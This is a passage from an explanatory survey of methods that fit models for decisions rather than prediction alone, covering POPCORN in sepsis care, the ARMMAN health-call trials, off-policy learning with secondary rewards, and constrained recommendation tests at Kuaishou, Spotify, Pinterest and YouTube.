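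ln( √(0.25 + σ²) / σ )

This is 1.63 for the irrelevant number and 0.66 for the clue. In the 2018 workshop paper *Prediction-Constrained POMDPs*, Futoma, Hughes and Doshi-Velez added more distractions. With two doors and eight numbers, a full description needs 2⁸ = 256 states, although two states are enough for the best policy.

The full paper, from 2020, adds a version with no irrelevant numbers. Every reading is negative if the first door is safe and positive if the second is, so one reading is enough to identify the safe door. But together the readings form a narrow cluster around 0 and a wide one around 1, and the best-fitting model assigns one state to each cluster. That model's policy had a value of −0.57. POPCORN's model fit the data slightly worse, but its policy had a value of 0.50.

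The policy's value cannot come from the model itself, because a model with wrongly optimistic rewards would then rate its own policy highly. Futoma and colleagues therefore fit the rewards separately and estimate the value from the records:

V = Σₜ γᵗ (Σₙ ρₙₜ rₙₜ) / (Σₙ ρₙₜ)

Here rₙₜ is the recorded reward for patient n at step t. The weight ρₙₜ is a product of ratios, one for each treatment up to step t. Each ratio is the new policy's probability of giving that treatment divided by the doctors' probability of giving it.

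On hospital records this estimate varied wildly, so the method bars the policy from any treatment that doctors would have chosen less than 3 per cent of the time in the same situation. It also subtracts a penalty that grows as the effective sample size shrinks. That size is (Σρ)² / Σρ², which is 100 for 100 records of equal weight but only about 4 if one record has a weight of 99 and the rest have a weight of 1. These changes keep the policy close to what doctors already do, where the records are informative, so the method could miss a much better treatment that doctors rarely use.

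Futoma and colleagues fitted five-state models to 2,500 recorded runs of a sepsis simulator, then tested the resulting policies directly in the simulator. The two-stage policy barely did better than choosing treatments at random. POPCORN's policy did about as well as one fitted for value alone, and its model predicted much better than the value-only model. All the policies were far from optimal.

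The clinical data covered 10,142 intensive-care stays by patients with dangerously low blood pressure. Every hour the policy chose a dose of fluids and a dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward was highest when the next blood pressure reading reached a standard target. On records held out from training, POPCORN's policies had much higher estimated values than the two-stage policy. The model fitted for value alone was useless for forecasting, with some errors in blood pressure and urine output thousands of times too large or worse. When the researchers kept the models but changed the reward to one based on blood lactate, the value-only model also gave a poor policy, whereas POPCORN's model adapted reasonably well. A designer who may later change the task therefore has a practical reason to keep the prediction objective.

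No patient received treatment under any of these policies, so their values are estimates. The estimates assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' recovery. If doctors gave vasopressors to patients who looked worse in ways that nobody wrote down, the drugs would seem less effective than they are. Neither more records nor a threshold on the estimated value would remove this confounding. The probabilities of the doctors' choices are also estimates, based on the 100 most similar situations in the data.

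### A field trial of fitting for prediction first

*Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that compared fitting a model for prediction with fitting it for decisions. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers, many of whom gradually stop listening. Health workers can phone only a few each week. A model predicts how likely each woman is to listen with and without a call, and a planning method ranks the women by how much a call would help over time.

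The team fitted this model in two ways. The two-stage version maximised the likelihood of past listening. The decision-focused version maximised the estimated listening that its choice of calls would produce, which corresponds to a very large λ in POPCORN. The team randomly assigned 9,000 women to three equal groups, two of which received 300 calls a week for six weeks. The third received none and had 1,765 weekly drops in engagement by the end of the study.

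| Model behind the calls | Drops prevented | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted for prediction | 181 | 10% |
| Fitted for decisions | 560 | 31% |

This is the best evidence from real users that fitting a model for prediction first can hurt performance on the task. It is consistent with earlier tests in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022), where the two-stage model had the lowest prediction error but led to worse decisions. The gap between the two approaches was larger with fewer records.

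The size of the effect is much less certain. In a 2021 trial with 23,003 women, a two-stage model had reduced the drops by 32 per cent, as much as the decision-focused model did later. *Decision-Focused Evaluation* (Verma, Verma and colleagues, 2023) compared that deployment with two others in 2022.

| Deployment | Mean prediction error | Effect of the calls |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 0.38 | Largest |
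| January 2022 | 0.45 | Smallest, not significant |
| May 2022 | 0.35 | In between, not significant |

The most accurate predictions did not bring the best results, but there were only three deployments, with different women and training data. More than 80 per cent of the women never received a call, so the researchers had to use others with similar listening habits to infer how those women would have responded.

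A later study with 34,453 women found significant improvements in health behaviour among those the decision-focused model selected for calls. The study compared calls with no calls, so it supports using listening as a task reward but doesn't show which way of fitting the model is better.

### When secondary rewards stand in for the task reward

Records often lack the task reward. An online shop can record every click immediately but may wait weeks to learn about a purchase. Suppose that, on average, 100 views of product A lead to ten clicks and one purchase, while 100 views of product B lead to five clicks and two purchases. A policy trained on clicks will recommend A however many records it has, which is an error due to bias. A policy trained on purchases may also recommend A, but this error is due to variance, because purchases are rare and chance can easily reverse the order.

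Takehi, Asami and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward*, combine both kinds of reward. Their objective is

(1 − β) V(task reward) + β V(secondary rewards)

where β expresses how much the designer values the secondary rewards for their own sake. Their method, HyPeR, predicts the task reward in every record, with the help of the secondary rewards. Where the task reward is known, it adds the prediction's error, divided by the probability of observing the reward. If one task reward in five is known, each error counts five times. This correction removes the bias, and good predictions keep the variance low.

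HyPeR also allows a training weight γ that differs from β, the weight that expresses the designer's true preference. If returns were known exactly, training with β would always be best. When return estimates are noisy, putting more weight on the frequently observed secondary rewards can produce a better policy even under the original objective, because the reduction in variance can outweigh the added bias. In simulations where task rewards were rarely observed, training partly on secondary rewards gave a higher task return than training for the task alone.

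Takehi and colleagues choose γ by training policies on one part of the records and estimating their value on another. A smaller training set would exaggerate the advantage of secondary rewards, because having less data increases variance but not bias, so they resample the training part until it is as large as the full set. The tuned weight consistently did better than γ = β in the simulations, and it also helped on KuaiRec, a dataset in which 1,411 people each watched all 3,317 short videos.

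The KuaiRec test was easier than most real problems. The task reward was watch time divided by the video's length, and Takehi and colleagues hid it in 80 per cent of records. But two of the four secondary rewards, visible in every record, showed whether that ratio was below 0.5 or at least 2. In a more typical problem, such as predicting purchases from clicks, the secondary reward is much less informative. The researchers did not test the method on a live service.

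### Watch time against shares and comments

The video company Kuaishou ran a live test. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation*, Cai, Zhan and colleagues (2022) wanted to maximise watch time without losing too many shares, downloads and comments. They first considered adding a weighted sum of these responses to watch time and training a single value model, a network that predicts future reward, on the total.

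They rejected this for two reasons. A single value model has to use one discount factor, but in their tests the best factor was 0.95 for watch time and 0 for the other responses. Watch time is also recorded for every video, while a user may watch dozens of videos without sharing or commenting, so the model can learn too little from the rarer responses. Using separate models improved the correlation between predicted and actual returns by only 0.19 per cent for watch time and 0.14 per cent for interactions, although the company considers gains of about 0.1 per cent meaningful.

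The paper's own method first trains a policy for interactions alone, then trains a second policy for watch time with a penalty for moving away from the first. The live test assigned 5 per cent of users to each of four policies and compared the policies with the existing system over one day.

| Policy | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, one value model | +0.31% | −0.71% | +0.15% | −1.31% |
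| Weighted sum, separate value models | +0.28% | −1.08% | −0.52% | −0.77% |
| Interactions only | +0.12% | +5.01% | +1.95% | −0.10% |
| Two-stage method | +0.34% | +3.32% | +1.79% | −0.62% |

The two-stage method clearly did better on shares and downloads, but its advantage in watch time over the first weighted sum was only 0.03 points. In *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023) report a slightly larger advantage of 0.07 points, but they count only differences of 0.1 per cent in watch time and 1 per cent in interactions as significant.

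The live results do not support the explanation about value models. The second weighted sum had separate value models and discount factors, yet it lost more shares than the first. The published paper omits the second weighted sum and reports the first one's figures under the name of a constrained method, RCPO. It does include separate models in an offline test on recorded data, where the estimated rate of "hate" responses was 28 per cent above the baseline with a single model and 8 per cent below it with separate models.

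None of the live policies enforced a threshold on shares or comments. Cai and colleagues (2022) used a fixed multiplier for the weighted sums because they found it hard to choose a required level of interactions. The penalty in their own method also has a fixed strength, so the experiment compares two ways of using fixed weights. They report one live weight for each weighted sum, and a larger weight on interactions might have recovered many of the lost shares.

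### Thresholds in live services

Spotify compared a fixed weight with an adaptive multiplier, λ, in *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems* (Moor, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026). The goal was to include a minimum amount of designated content in playlists without reducing listening. The adaptive method builds a playlist one track at a time, adding λ to the score of each designated track and updating λ after every choice. For example, if the target is 5 designated tracks out of 20 and the step size is 0.4, each designated track chosen multiplies λ by 0.74, and each other track chosen multiplies it by 1.11. A fixed weight keeps promoting designated tracks even after the playlist has enough of them.

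About a million users took part in the live test. The figures are changes from a system that considered only listening.

| Method | Designated content's share of streams | Skip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | +3.60% | +0.42% |
| Adaptive multiplier | +5.44% | +0.16% |

The adaptive method did better on both measures, and total listening time did not fall. Moor and colleagues say the gain did not reduce user satisfaction, but users skipped slightly more often than with the original system. The live test used only one setting of each method. In offline tests that varied the settings, the adaptive method did better at almost every level of designated content, but those tests reordered old playlists and could not show how listeners would have reacted to the new order. The company does not disclose what the designated content was, so outsiders cannot judge whether the target was worth pursuing.

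At Pinterest, designers set the weights for advertising by hand, with different values for campaigns that seek clicks, purchases or views. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (2025) reports a live test in which the reward counted only revenue, not the estimated value to users. The test showed a trade-off between revenue and user satisfaction but did not include a constraint.

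YouTube's system comes closest to a live check of whether a threshold that holds on recorded data also holds for users. The system, described in *ACT* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), regularly searches for the smallest weights that keep several secondary measures above set levels. To avoid confounding, YouTube shows random pairs of videos in prominent positions for a small fraction of requests. For each candidate set of weights, the system works out which video in each pair would rank higher and averages the users' responses to those videos. Over 100 past experiments, this estimate had a correlation of 0.82 with the change later measured in users' behaviour, which leaves about a third of the variation unexplained.

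The researchers then changed the ranking model in a way they knew would lower one of the secondary measures. With the old fixed weight, the measure fell by 13.40 per cent in live use. With weights the system had chosen to meet the threshold, it still fell by 2.25 per cent, whereas routine retraining moves it by about 0.8 per cent. If the threshold was the measure's previous level, the chosen weights met the constraint in the estimates but violated it in live use. Chang and colleagues give no figures for the primary objective, so it is unknown how much, if at all, recovering most of the loss reduced that objective.
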